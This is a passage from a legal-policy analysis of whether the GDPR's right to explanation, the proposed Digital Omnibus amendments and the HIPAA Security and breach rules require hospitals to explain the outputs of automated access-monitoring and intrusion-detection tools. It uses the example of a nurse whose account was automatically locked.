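The Court also held that a controller does not satisfy the right to an explanation by simply sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail. Neither is concise and intelligible enough to be an explanation.

This departs from the expert's list, which had treated the formula as part of the minimum. The Court found the "mere communication" of a formula insufficient, but it did not bar controllers from disclosing one. A hospital that sent the nurse only the tool's full specification would therefore fall short of the requirement, even though it had concealed nothing.

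The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which fits the rest of the judgment better. Without those words, a list of the data would almost be enough, and CK could have learned that her address was used but not whether it counted against her.

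The controller has this duty even when the system is complicated. The judgment contains no exception for machine-learning models, so a hospital could not refuse the nurse an explanation on the grounds that the vendor's neural network is too complex to describe. The hospital can choose how to comply, for example by using a simpler model, getting better information from the vendor or using a separate explanation method, as long as the explanation describes what the tool actually did.

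The Court said that, for profiling like that in CK's case, a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court didn't call it that. The hospital might write that the session would have scored 0.45, and the account would have stayed open, if the schedule had listed the nurse on the patient's ward.

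The Court phrased this as something the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find", so it is one acceptable approach, not a requirement. A single statement of this kind also might not always be enough. The sentence about the schedule omits that the tool also compared surnames, and a nurse with a common surname might want to object to that too. A careful hospital would name the data it used and say which changes would have mattered.

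The Court distinguished the explanation of a decision from the facts used to make it. CK could check that her date of birth or address was correct by relying on the opening words of Article 15(1), which give everyone access to their own personal data. That right applies whether or not a human took the decision, so the nurse could ask for the log entry and the schedule data even if a privacy officer had reviewed the alert before anyone locked the account. The score should be included too, since the Court noted that data a controller generates itself can be personal data that the person is entitled to know about.

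The same applied to the contradictory score. If Dun & Bradstreet had made a different assessment for the phone company, CK could demand it under her right of access, and Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain why it differed from the one it had sent her. She would still have to rely largely on Dun & Bradstreet's own account, so she would not get the independent check that the expert wanted. But the explanation must describe the calculation actually used. A hospital, for example, could not explain the nurse's lock by citing its written policy if the software had applied a different threshold.

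### Back to Vienna, and the limits of the ruling

The Court of Justice answered the Vienna Administrative Court's questions about EU law and left that court to decide CK's case, as it does whenever a national court refers questions to it. The Administrative Court then had to specify what Dun & Bradstreet must provide and enforce the 2019 decision. It no longer had to treat the expert's list as the legal minimum, but it could not accept "equal weighting" either. If the company believes that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show that part to the regulator or the court, which decides how much CK receives.

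The Court of Justice points out in its press release that other national courts facing the same issue must also follow its interpretation, so the ruling matters beyond Austria. The reasoning would also apply outside credit scoring, for example to an automatic account lock, provided that the lock qualifies as a solely automated decision.

The ruling's main limit is that it covers only automated decision-making "within the meaning of Article 22(1)". The Court neither adopted nor rejected the broader reading that Edwards and Veale had suggested. An employee whose session appears on a list that an investigator properly reviews cannot use the judgment to demand an explanation of the score.

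The right also depends on a request, because the Court based it on Article 15, so the hospital does not have to explain every lock unprompted. Once the nurse asks, the GDPR normally gives the hospital up to a month to respond, which is far too slow for someone locked out mid-shift. A human who can quickly restore access would be more useful then, and the explanation would matter later, in a dispute over a warning or dismissal. Enforcing the right can take much longer, as in CK's case, where more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment in Luxembourg.

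The Court did not specify which technical method controllers should use to explain decisions. It did not mention SHAP, LIME or any other tool, and did not set a level of accuracy for explanations. It also did not ban models whose workings are hard to follow, but a hospital that uses such a model to make solely automated decisions bears the risk of being unable to explain one. The hospital would be sensible to raise this with a vendor before signing a contract.

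### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would amend articles on which the Court based its ruling. It would change Article 22, which determines when the right to an explanation applies, and Article 12, which governs when a controller can refuse a request. It would not change the wording of Article 15(1)(h).

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February 2026, reproduces the Commission's wording and the member states' first changes to it. Article 22(1) currently begins with a person's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. In the Commission's version, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" in the three cases that are now exceptions to that right. The article would therefore permit such decisions under certain conditions instead of granting a right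 with exceptions. This might change little for a controller that already treats Article 22 as a restriction, as the Irish regulator does.

The looser contract exception would matter more, since it would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The hospital could argue that the automatic lock is necessary for the nurse's employment contract even though a privacy officer could lock accounts by hand. It would still have to show that the lock itself was necessary. The Commission would also replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22 with a single one, leaving the safeguards in Article 22(3) referring to a paragraph that no longer exists. That looks like a drafting slip, but it affects the rights on which the Court based its reasoning.

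The member states' early draft seemed to drop these changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Part of the Commission's idea remains in the Council's June draft negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its explanatory recital again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The recital also appears to keep the point that a controller may automate a decision under a contract even if a human could have taken it, and it adds that a controller with several equally effective automated options should choose the least intrusive. If the final law includes the idea only in this recital, courts would have guidance on how to read "necessary" but no new rule in the article.

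The changes to access requests could matter more to the nurse. Controllers can already refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, or charge a fee for them. The Commission would extend this to requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A controller would also only have to show reasonable grounds for believing that a request is excessive. The Commission suggested treating very broad requests as excessive.

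Employees often ask for their data because they are in a dispute with their employer. A nurse facing dismissal wants an explanation of the score to keep the job, and a hospital might object that this is a purpose other than data protection. That objection would be weak under current law, because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a patient could have a first free copy of their dental records even if they wanted it to prepare a claim against the dentist. According to Turki's summary, a study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

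The February draft from the Council of the EU narrowed the Commission's wording. A controller would have to demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention, for instance by showing that they had offered to withdraw the request in return for some benefit. The June draft says that repeated requests are not automatically excessive, but its examples of abuse include requests intended to adversely affect a judicial procedure or to deliberately burden public authorities. A public hospital in litigation with a nurse might try to cite both examples against the nurse's request. Asking for evidence is not the same as harming a procedure, but the hospital's lawyers could use the wording to argue that it is.

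The Commission's relaxation of the advance notice under Article 13 is less of a threat to hospital staff. Under the Council of the EU's February draft, the exemption would not apply if the controller carries out automated decision-making under Article 22(1) or if the processing is likely to create a high risk. The accompanying recital gives employment as an example of a field where the exemption does not fit.

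The member states took longer than planned to agree. Between January and June, their negotiators worked through five compromise texts, while the part of the package that amends the AI Act went ahead separately. The governments were due to approve the negotiating mandate at the end of June, but it came off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by AAVIT, a Czech industry association. The governments agreed in October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added safeguards on using sensitive data to train AI. White does not mention Article 22, and the draft wording of that article may have changed after June.

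The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was backing away from simplifying the GDPR and had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

Parliament is further behind. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. An early draft report would have strengthened privacy protections and rolled back measures meant to ease compliance, MLex reported in *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. But the political groups were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. In March the heads of government called for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026, but Parliament is not expected to settle its position until February 2027,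 and negotiations on the final text cannot begin until it does.

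## What HIPAA requires, and whether any of it amounts to explanation

HIPAA has no counterpart to Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. Its Security Rule, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, does not require anyone to explain how software reached a result. HHS issued most of the text in 2003 and last amended it in 2013.

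On one reading that settles the matter. The other reading infers a duty to explain from what a hospital must record, review and prove.

The rule's flexibility supports the first reading, as do the missing words. A hospital may use "any security measures" that reasonably and appropriately implement the standards, taking into account its size, technical capabilities, the cost, and the likelihood and seriousness of the risks. It would be odd if a rule this flexible also contained an unstated ban on opaque software.

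HHS also required reasons explicitly where it wanted them. A hospital can decide against an "addressable" specification in the Security Rule if it would be unreasonable in the hospital's circumstances, but the hospital must document why. Under the Privacy Rule, a hospital that needs extra time to answer a patient's request for records must give the patient its reasons in writing. No similar provision covers the output of a security tool. The second reading therefore depends on showing that a hospital could not meet its other duties without an explanation.

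### Risk analysis, log review and sanctions

Section 164.308(a)(1) requires a hospital to prevent, detect, contain and correct security violations. Its specifications include a risk analysis, a regular review of system activity and a policy on sanctions for staff.

The risk analysis must be an "accurate and thorough assessment" of the risks to ePHI. It should cover an access-monitoring tool because the tool handles patient data and can fail. The tool might miss a snooping employee, which threatens confidentiality, or lock out a nurse who urgently needs a chart, which threatens availability. The hospital should be able to show that it has considered how often these failures happen and in what circumstances.

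The hospital can find out by testing, for example by running the tool on old sessions that investigators have already judged and counting the mistakes. This would not show why one session scored 0.80, but the risk analysis does not depend on that. Still, a hospital that knew only that the vendor recommended a threshold of 0.60 would struggle to call its analysis thorough. The provision seems to require some general understanding of the tool, which is closer to a description of the system than to an explanation of one decision.

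The activity review requires the hospital to have procedures for regularly reviewing records such as audit logs and access reports. An unexplained alert can be part of a good review. The privacy officer sees the 0.80, opens the log, notices the shared surname and calls the ward manager to ask whether the nurse was working there. Reasons from the tool would have saved time, but the officer has still reviewed the activity. The review fails if officers routinely dismiss alerts because they can't understand them.

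The sessions that the tool does not flag are a bigger problem. Suppose it scores 50,000 sessions a day and the privacy office looks only at the 40 that exceed the threshold. This is a sensible way to review the logs if the tool ranks sessions well, but if it ranks them badly, the office has examined 40 sessions more or less at random and ignored the rest. The office could find out which is true by checking a sample of low-scoring sessions, but not by reading explanations of the 40 alerts.

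The sanctions provision requires the hospital to apply "appropriate sanctions" against staff who fail to comply with its security policies. A high score alone can't establish that someone broke a policy. The nurse's 0.80 is consistent with innocent access, so the hospital needs evidence from outside the tool before it disciplines anyone. The automatic lock is harder to classify, but it is probably a way to contain a possible violation rather than a sanction, since it takes effect before anyone has decided whether the nurse did something wrong.

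This gives the nurse some indirect protection, because HHS can ask the hospital to justify a sanction, but the nurse still has no right to the reasons. Individuals also can't sue under HIPAA. The Security Rule requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary ePHI in an emergency, which could help a nurse who is locked out during a shift.

### Audit controls and written records

Section 164.312(b) requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing ePHI. The word "examine" is the Security Rule's best support for the second reading, since one could argue that a hospital that receives scores it cannot interpret has not examined anything.

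The rest of the provision weakens this argument because it allows the mechanisms to be "hardware, software, and/or procedural", so software may do the examining. A tool that compares every session with shifts and care relationships examines activity in the ordinary sense of the word, even if nobody can say how it weighs them. An unexplained alert would therefore probably satisfy section 164.312(b).

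Section 164.308(a)(6) then requires the hospital to identify and respond to suspected or known security incidents, limit the harm where practicable, and document the incidents and their outcomes. Security incidents include attempts at unauthorised access as well as successful ones. In the nurse's case, a good file might record that the session scored 0.80, the account locked at 14:10, the ward manager confirmed an unscheduled shift and the privacy office restored access at 14:50. Anyone reading it would understand what happened and why the hospital closed the case, without learning anything about the model. A file containing only "0.80, closed" would technically record an outcome, but an inspector couldn't tell how the hospital had reached it.

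Section 164.316 requires a hospital to have written policies and procedures, and to keep a written record of any action or assessment that the Security Rule requires it to document. The hospital must keep these documents for six years and make them available to the people who carry out the procedures. The section does not itself require an explanation, because other provisions determine what the hospital must document.

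The six-year period creates a practical difficulty with machine learning because the vendor may have replaced the model several times before an inspector asks about an old alert, and the current version might score the same session differently. A prudent hospital would keep enough information to reconstruct the old score, although the rule does not require this. The hospital must also evaluate its security measures periodically and change them when needed, which is another reason to test the tool after each major update.

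### When a tool closes an incident by itself

The second reading is stronger under the breach rules, eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*. If someone obtains, opens, uses or discloses patient information in a way the Privacy Rule does not permit, the law presumes a breach. The hospital must then tell the patient without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. It must also tell HHS.

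Under section 164.402, the hospital can escape the presumption by demonstrating a low probability that the information has been compromised. It needs a risk assessment covering at least four factors:

- what information was involved, and how easily it could identify someone;
- who used the information or received it;
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it;
- how far the hospital has reduced the risk.

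Section 164.414 places the burden of proof on the hospital. After an impermissible use or disclosure, the hospital must be able to show either that it sent every required notice or that the incident was not a breach.

Some security products can close low-risk incidents without involving a person. Suppose a clerk looks at a chart without a work reason, and the tool gives the incident a risk of 0.15 and closes it. A year later, the patient complains. The hospital now has to demonstrate a low probability of compromise, and the score doesn't do that because it contains no information about the four factors. Good test results might show that the tool is usually right, but the rule requires an assessment of this incident, so an unexplained output clearly isn't enough.

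However, the hospital lacks an account of the incident, which is different from an account of the model. A privacy officer could write an account of the incident without knowing how the software works. In the assessment, the officer might write that the clerk saw a name and an appointment time, viewed nothing else, and confirmed in writing that the information had gone no further. Software could write the assessment too, provided the file contained the supporting evidence. A feature attribution showing that the hour of the login contributed 0.05 and the clerk's job 0.10 would be much less useful, because it would explain the score but not address the four factors.

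The burden of proof also applies only after a violation of the Privacy Rule. If the tool closes the alert on the nurse's session because it finds a care relationship, it has treated the access as permitted, and permitted access is not presumed to be a breach. There is also an exception for unintentional access made in good faith and within the scope of a person's authority, as long as no improper use or disclosure follows. A hospital could argue that most of the alerts its tool closes never reach the four-factor test.

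The hospital can rely on that argument only if the tool is right about which sessions were permitted. The law treats a breach as discovered on the first day the hospital knew of it, or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. HHS could argue that a hospital was not diligent if it let software dismiss alerts and never checked the results. The 60 days might then have started when the tool first flagged the session, long before any human learned of the problem. Closing alerts without explanation would therefore be risky, but regularly checking a sample of them would reduce that risk at least as well as explanations would.

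An older case shows why the reasons for closing an incident matter. HHS's *Resolution Agreements*, a list of its settlements and penalties, includes a $2.175 million settlement from November 2019 with hospitals that had failed to notify HHS properly of a breach. Sentara, the Virginia and North Carolina health system that the hospitals belonged to, had sent 577 patients' information to wrong addresses but reported only eight people as affected, because it wrongly believed that a mailing counted as a breach only if it revealed a diagnosis, treatment or other medical information. The authorities could correct this because Sentara could state the rule it had followed. A model trained on Sentara's past decisions might have learned the same rule without anyone noticing.

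Patients do receive an explanation of sorts in the notice a hospital must send them after a breach. The notice must describe in plain language what happened, what types of information were involved, what the hospital is doing about it and how patients can protect themselves. The hospital could write this without mentioning an AI tool's score. The nurse or clerk who opened the record has no right to a notice.

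### What patients can ask to see

The Privacy Rule gives patients access to information about themselves in a "designated record set". HHS's *South Broward Hospital District d/b/a Memorial Healthcare System Notice of Proposed Determination* (2024) quotes the definition, which includes medical and billing records and other groups of records that a hospital uses, even in part, "to make decisions about individuals". That wording is a little like the GDPR's, and it offers patients the most promising way to obtain an automated output under HIPAA.

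HIPAA's right of access probably covers some scores. If a model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, and the hospital stores the estimate and uses it to decide on treatment, the patient should be able to obtain the number. The right usually doesn't cover the model's logic, because a "record" must include protected health information, and a general formula or set of weights normally contains nothing about the patient. HHS's guidance on access also says that providers need not create explanatory materials or analyses that do not already exist. A patient could therefore receive a score with no indication of what produced it. If the hospital had already stored an explanation of the score in the patient's record, the patient could ask for that too.

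HHS wrote the notice about Memorial Healthcare System, a public system in Florida. A patient first asked Memorial in December 2020 for the tracings from an electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and received them 273 days later. HHS proposed a $100,000 penalty, and Memorial settled for $60,000, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Memorial Healthcare System fined $60K for HIPAA violation* (2025). The violation was the delay, so HHS did not need to decide what counts as a record. But the case shows that patients can demand raw machine output that most of them could not interpret. Access under HIPAA means getting the information, not the understandable explanation that the Court of Justice required.

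The boundary is less clear for newer kinds of records. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes an unusual legal dispute over a patient's attempt to obtain an AI-enabled recording of a telehealth visit.

An access-monitoring tool's score is a weaker candidate than a sepsis score. The alert may name the patient whose chart the nurse opened, but the hospital uses it to decide what to do about the nurse. HIPAA defines an "individual" as the person whom the health information is about, so the nurse does not qualify. The patient could argue that the hospital also used the alert to decide whether to send a breach notice, and that this was a decision about the patient. The wording allows this reading, but it stretches a definition that otherwise deals with care, billing and insurance. Even if the argument succeeded, it would cover only the alert, not the model.

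Section 164.528 entitles patients to an accounting of certain disclosures of their information over the previous six years. The hospital must state when it disclosed the information, to whom, what it disclosed and, briefly, for what purpose. Stating the purpose comes close to giving a reason, but the accounting covers only disclosures, which are releases of information outside the organisation. A nurse who opens a chart inside the hospital is using the information, so the accounting would not include it. If the nurse then told a relative what was in the chart, the hospital would have to include that disclosure.

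In 2011 HHS proposed a further right to an "access report" listing everyone who had opened a patient's electronic record. In 2018 it said it intended to withdraw the proposal. The report would have helped patients discover snooping, but it would have given them names and times, not the hospital's reasons for finding a session suspicious or harmless.

HHS has amended the right of access for other purposes. The new rule appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026 and takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Organisations then have 180 days to comply, according to Pennic (2026) in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. They will have to answer access requests within 15 calendar days instead of 30, with one possible 30-day extension.

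The amendments also define an electronic health record, which according to Pennic covers records that clinicians and staff create, gather, manage or consult, including imaging, laboratory and billing data. Patients should receive a clinical score in such a record sooner under the new deadline. Neither Pennic nor GAO mentions a duty to explain automated outputs. Summaries can leave out details of a long rule, but it would be surprising if both left out a new right to explanation. The amendments' stated aims are better access for patients, better coordination of care and less regulatory burden.

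### What the government has enforced

The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the part of HHS that enforces HIPAA, has repeatedly acted against organisations that did not look at their logs. One of the most expensive cases involved Memorial Healthcare System. HHS announced the settlement in *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (February 2017).

According to HHS, as quoted by Healthcare Dive, someone used the login of a former employee of an affiliated physician's office every day from April 2011 to April 2012 without anyone noticing, which affected 80,000 people. Memorial later discovered more improper access, which brought the total to 115,000 patients, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *OCR Settlement Emphasizes Importance of Audit Controls*. Memorial had identified the lack of log review as a risk several times in its own risk analyses between 2007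 and 2012. A fairly crude tool could have caught the daily use of a former employee's account.

BayCare Health System, also in Florida, paid $800,000 in a settlement that HHS (2025) announced that May. A patient had complained that a stranger contacted her with photographs of her printed medical records and a video of someone scrolling through them on a screen. The login used to view the records belonged to a former non-clinical employee of a physician's practice that had access to BayCare's system. OCR found that BayCare had potentially failed to control access properly, reduce known risks and regularly review system activity. OCR will monitor the company for two years.

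The Yakima case is closer to the nurse's. Security guards in the emergency department of Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital, in Washington State, used their own logins to read patients' records without any job-related purpose. HHS (2023) reports that 23 guards did this and that the records included addresses, insurance details and some treatment notes. According to a separate HHS notice, the guards opened the records of 419 people and the hospital paid $240,000. The guards had valid accounts, so a tool that only looked for stolen passwords would probably have missed them. Detecting them required checking whether each person had a reason to open each record, which access-monitoring tools try to do.

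HHS also lists a $4.75 million settlement over a malicious insider (February 2024) and a $2.15 million penalty against Jackson Health System (October 2019).

OCR has also pursued companies over incidents they did not report. In March 2026 it settled with MMG Fusion, a Maryland software company and business associate, after a complaint about an unreported intrusion in December 2020. Saul Ewing's *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR Following Alleged PHI Breach* notes that the potential violations included failures to follow the breach notification rules and that the company admitted no wrongdoing. An access-monitoring vendor that is a business associate must itself notify the hospital of breaches, so it could face a similar investigation if its software wrongly closed an incident.

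Most of the recent cases concern ransomware. In July, HHS (2026) announced a settlement with OSF Healthcare System, OCR's twenty-first ransomware enforcement action. OCR still often criticizes weak risk analyses, as the title of Healthcare Innovation's *In Breach Settlements, OCR Continues to Call Out Weak Risk Analyses* suggests.

None of these cases appears to have centred on software that nobody could explain. At Memorial and BayCare, OCR objected that the organisations had not regularly reviewed activity, and at Yakima the problem was the guards' snooping. After the BayCare settlement, OCR published advice to record, examine and regularly review system activity, but did not mention explaining the results of automated analysis. No title in HHS's list, which runs to August 2025, refers to artificial intelligence, but titles reveal little about the facts, so an opaque tool may still have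 played some part in a case.

The lack of such a case is only moderate evidence for the first reading. OCR takes years to finish investigations, and almost seven passed between the complaint against BayCare and the settlement. Disputes about the security tools hospitals use now may not become public until the 2030s. Most cases also end in settlements over "potential" violations, so OCR rarely has to argue before a judge about what a word like "examine" requires.

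### The proposed Security Rule

In January 2025 HHS proposed the first major revision of the Security Rule in more than a decade. The proposal would largely remove the distinction between required and addressable specifications and make hospitals keep an inventory of technology that could affect ePHI.

In the explanatory text, HHS said that HIPAA protects ePHI in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data if a covered entity or business associate maintains it for functions that HIPAA covers. HHS also expected the risk analysis to consider what ePHI an AI tool uses, who receives the data and who receives the output. These questions are about where patient data goes, so a hospital could answer all of them about its access-monitoring tool without knowing why the nurse scored 0.80.

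The proposal has been unpopular with the industry, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of electronic health records, makes a typical complaint in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026). It objects that the proposal would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without saying which standards those are. Any duty to explain an alert would raise the same problem, because HHS would have to define a sufficient explanation or leave hospitals to guess.

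HHS has postponed its decision, and the federal regulatory agenda now lists the final rule for July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The law firm expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones that reduce risk most. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, also thinks a final rule in some form remains likely. The EHR Association would prefer a new proposal, which would delay any change further. Until HHS acts, the 2013 version of the Security Rule still applies.

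## The argument that hospitals need explainable security tools to prove compliance

Most of what a hospital's security tools do falls outside both patients' access rights under HIPAA and the GDPR's right to an explanation. Engineers and security companies still often write that privacy law requires these tools to be explainable. That claim is wrong in its usual form, but a better version is based on hospitals' obligations to regulators.

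### What engineers and vendors claim

*An explainable multi-head attention network for healthcare IoT threat detection* (Alqazzaz, 2026) presents an intrusion detection system for connected medical devices. Alqazzaz writes that the GDPR and the US Food and Drug Administration's rules on medical devices "require explainable automated decisions relating to patients", and labels the system "GDPR/FDA Compliance Ready" in a comparison with other systems.

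However, this system classifies network traffic using only data about connections, not their contents. An alert that a heart monitor is sending unusual bursts of data is not a decision about the patient wearing it. Alqazzaz also says the GDPR's duty to give meaningful information covers any automated decision-making system that involves individuals. This omits the conditions in Article 22(1) that the decision be solely automated and seriously affect someone. The features the system highlighted matched experts' descriptions of the attacks 94.6% of the time. This suggests that the explanations could be useful to analysts, but it has little to do with whether they satisfy the law.

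Vendors make similar claims. The security company Palo Alto Networks writes in *What Is Explainable AI (XAI)?* that the GDPR "grants individuals the right to an explanation of decisions made by automated systems". It adds that AI for detecting threats "must provide explanations for each alert", because security staff could not otherwise understand or trust the alerts. That reason is practical rather than legal. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, quotes the sentence about alerts in an article that later calls explainability a "regulatory necessity", so a practical point ends up supporting a legal claim.

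The same unsupported step appears in research. *Explainable AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT Environments* first mentions that the law requires reasons for a refused loan, then states that an intrusion detection system "must explain to the security analyst" why it blocked some traffic, but cites no law for the second duty.

In *How Explainable AI Reduces Healthcare Cyber Risks*, Censinet writes that under HIPAA "every alert, access decision, or automated action needs a clear audit trail" showing the data and reasoning behind it. That goes well beyond HIPAA's rules on reviewing and documenting activity. But Censinet also describes a realistic problem, in which a hospital can't tell investigators why its software granted access or missed something suspicious.

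Some engineers are more careful about claiming compliance. *An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection* describes a system that lets hospitals train a shared detector without pooling their raw records. The design may help hospitals comply with the GDPR and HIPAA, but the researchers warn that it "does not by itself establish regulatory compliance". A hospital would also need, for example, suitable contracts and access controls.

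### The argument from duties to regulators

The better version of the argument has three steps. A hospital must prove to the authorities that it protects personal data properly. It can't prove this if it relies on a tool it doesn't understand. So it needs tools it can explain. This argument doesn't require anyone to have a right to an explanation, or any automated decision about a person. If it succeeds, it covers malware filters and intrusion detection systems as well as the tool that locked the nurse's account.

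Several articles of the GDPR support the first step:

- **Accountability (Articles 5(2) and 24):** The hospital must follow the GDPR's basic principles, such as fairness, accuracy, security and collecting no more data than necessary. It must also be able to demonstrate that it does so, and must review its measures when necessary.
- **Security (Article 32):** Its protective measures must suit the risks, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. The hospital should regularly test whether they work.
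- **Breach notification (Articles 33 and 34):** It must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The report describes the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected where possible, the likely consequences and the hospital's response. If the risk to people is high, the hospital must usually tell them too. It must keep a record of every breach, even those it need not report.
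- **Impact assessment (Article 35):** In its assessment, the hospital must describe the processing it plans, say whether this is necessary and proportionate, and explain how it will reduce the risks to people.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the reporting deadline to 96 hours and require reports only of breaches likely to cause a high risk.

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), or NIS2, adds duties specific to cybersecurity. It applies to medium-sized and large healthcare providers, including most hospitals, and member states implement it through their own laws. Hospitals must manage the risks to their systems, including risks from suppliers, and have procedures for assessing whether their security measures work. Senior managers must approve and oversee these measures, and can be held liable if the hospital breaks the rules.

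After a significant incident, a hospital must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Within a month of that notification, it must also submit a final report that describes the incident in detail and gives the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered it and the measures taken in response.

Under Recital 51 of the NIS2 directive, member states should encourage the use of AI that could improve the detection and prevention of cyberattacks, as long as its use complies with data protection law.

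The second step, that proof requires understanding, has some official support. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data under a law that closely resembles the GDPR. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) calls interpretability and explainability "prerequisites" for complying with that law. Here the terms refer to the organisation's own understanding of its system, which the guidance distinguishes from the duty to inform the people concerned. An organisation with this understanding can find errors and bias, notice misuse and let auditors examine the system.

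EDPS suggests milder measures than the word "prerequisites" implies. The organisation should document which type of model it uses and why, where the training data came from, how accurate the system is for different groups, and the system's known biases and limits. It should also consider methods such as SHAP and LIME, and analyse the system's outputs statistically. A hospital could do all this with a neural network. One of EDPS's examples is a neural network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, with LIME marking the parts of the image that influenced the diagnosis. EDPS addresses the guidance to EU institutions, not hospitals, and warns readers not to rely on it as a set of compliance guidelines.

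### A framework that links legal duties to files

In *XAI-Compliance-by-Design*, Goncalves and Correia (2026) try to show what proof of compliance could look like in practice. Their framework creates a set of records each time an organisation trains and evaluates a model. Software then checks the records at six "gates" before anyone can deploy the model. It blocks the model if, for example, a file or an explanation is missing, and raises an alarm if a file no longer matches its cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint), because somebody may have altered the file.

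The centre of the framework is a table that links legal duties to technical outputs. It also covers the EU's AI Act and an international standard for managing AI. In simplified form, its GDPR entries are:

| GDPR provision | What the organisation should show | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13–15 (information and access) | How the model works in general and in individual cases | Reports from methods such as SHAP and LIME |
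| Article 12 (clear communication) | Explanations suited to different readers | Description of the model, audit summary |
| Article 5(2) (accountability) | What happened, what someone decided and why, and that the records are unaltered | Event log, decision file, hashes |
| Article 5(1)(d) (accuracy) | That it has described and checked its data | Data description, validation report |
| Article 22 (automated decisions) | That a human had oversight | Record of approval or override |
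| Article 25 (data protection by design) | Which duties have evidence behind them | Coverage report |

The table omits Articles 24 and 32 to 35, although the argument from duties to regulators depends on them. Goncalves and Correia present the table as an illustration, so they could add more rows. But the existing rows also fit poorly with the view that accountability requires explainable models. For Article 5(2), which covers accountability, the table lists logs, hashes and a file recording a decision. It lists the SHAP and LIME reports under Articles 13 to 15, which concern what individuals can learn.

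The entry for Article 22 is also doubtful because it records human approval to deploy the model, whereas Article 22 concerns decisions about people. A manager's signature approving the access-monitoring tool in January would not show that anyone had considered the nurse's session in June.

To try out the framework, Goncalves and Correia generated 10,000 artificial network connections, about a fifth of them attacks. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, on 80% of the connections and tested it on the other 2,000. They used SHAP to summarise which features mattered overall and LIME to explain selected cases.

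The model classified 99.05% of the test connections correctly and caught 97.8% of the attacks. This is unsurprising because the generator gave attacks much higher error rates than normal traffic. The generator could also deliberately mislabel 1% of the connections to keep the task from being perfectly easy. That would be about 20 of the 2,000 test connections, and the model made 19 mistakes. Goncalves and Correia acknowledge that these scores are not evidence of how well the model would detect real intrusions.

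They mainly compared the framework's records with those of a basic set-up that logs only settings, scores and the model itself. The framework did better on all six measures, including completeness, protection against tampering and ease of reconstructing events. However, several of the measures only check for files that the framework was built to produce, so the basic set-up had little chance of scoring well on them. Nobody timed an actual reconstruction, and no auditor or data protection officer took part. The article's conclusion also states that the work includes no evaluation on real or synthetic data, which contradicts the article's own account of the experiment.

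A test on synthetic data can show that ordinary software can create these records, link them to a particular version of a model and reveal later changes. This is useful because a hospital that can't tell which version scored a session last year will struggle in any investigation. But the test can't show that the records satisfy the law, because Article 32 requires security that suits the risks, and artificial connections put no patient at risk. Goncalves and Correia also chose which file would count as evidence for which article. The experiment didn't test those choices, and a regulator might not accept them.

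*XAI-Compliance-by-Design* (2025), an earlier version of the article, reports "limited predictive performance" in its abstract but reaches the same conclusion about supporting audits. A hospital could therefore have a complete and tamper-proof file, including SHAP reports, on a detector that misses many attacks, and it might still be in breach of Article 32.

### What a hospital can prove with an opaque tool

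The GDPR's duties to regulators do not specify any type of model or method of explanation. Recital 15 says that the protection of personal data should be technologically neutral. So a hospital can accept that it must prove compliance but deny that it needs an explainable model to do so.

The tool's value for security depends mainly on whether it catches intruders and snoopers without disrupting care. To test this, the hospital could ask some employees to open dummy records without a work reason. Suppose the tool flags 46 of 50 such sessions and wrongly locks three real accounts a month. An inspector would learn more about the hospital's security from these figures than from a list of the factors behind each alert, because the list contains nothing about the four sessions the tool missed.

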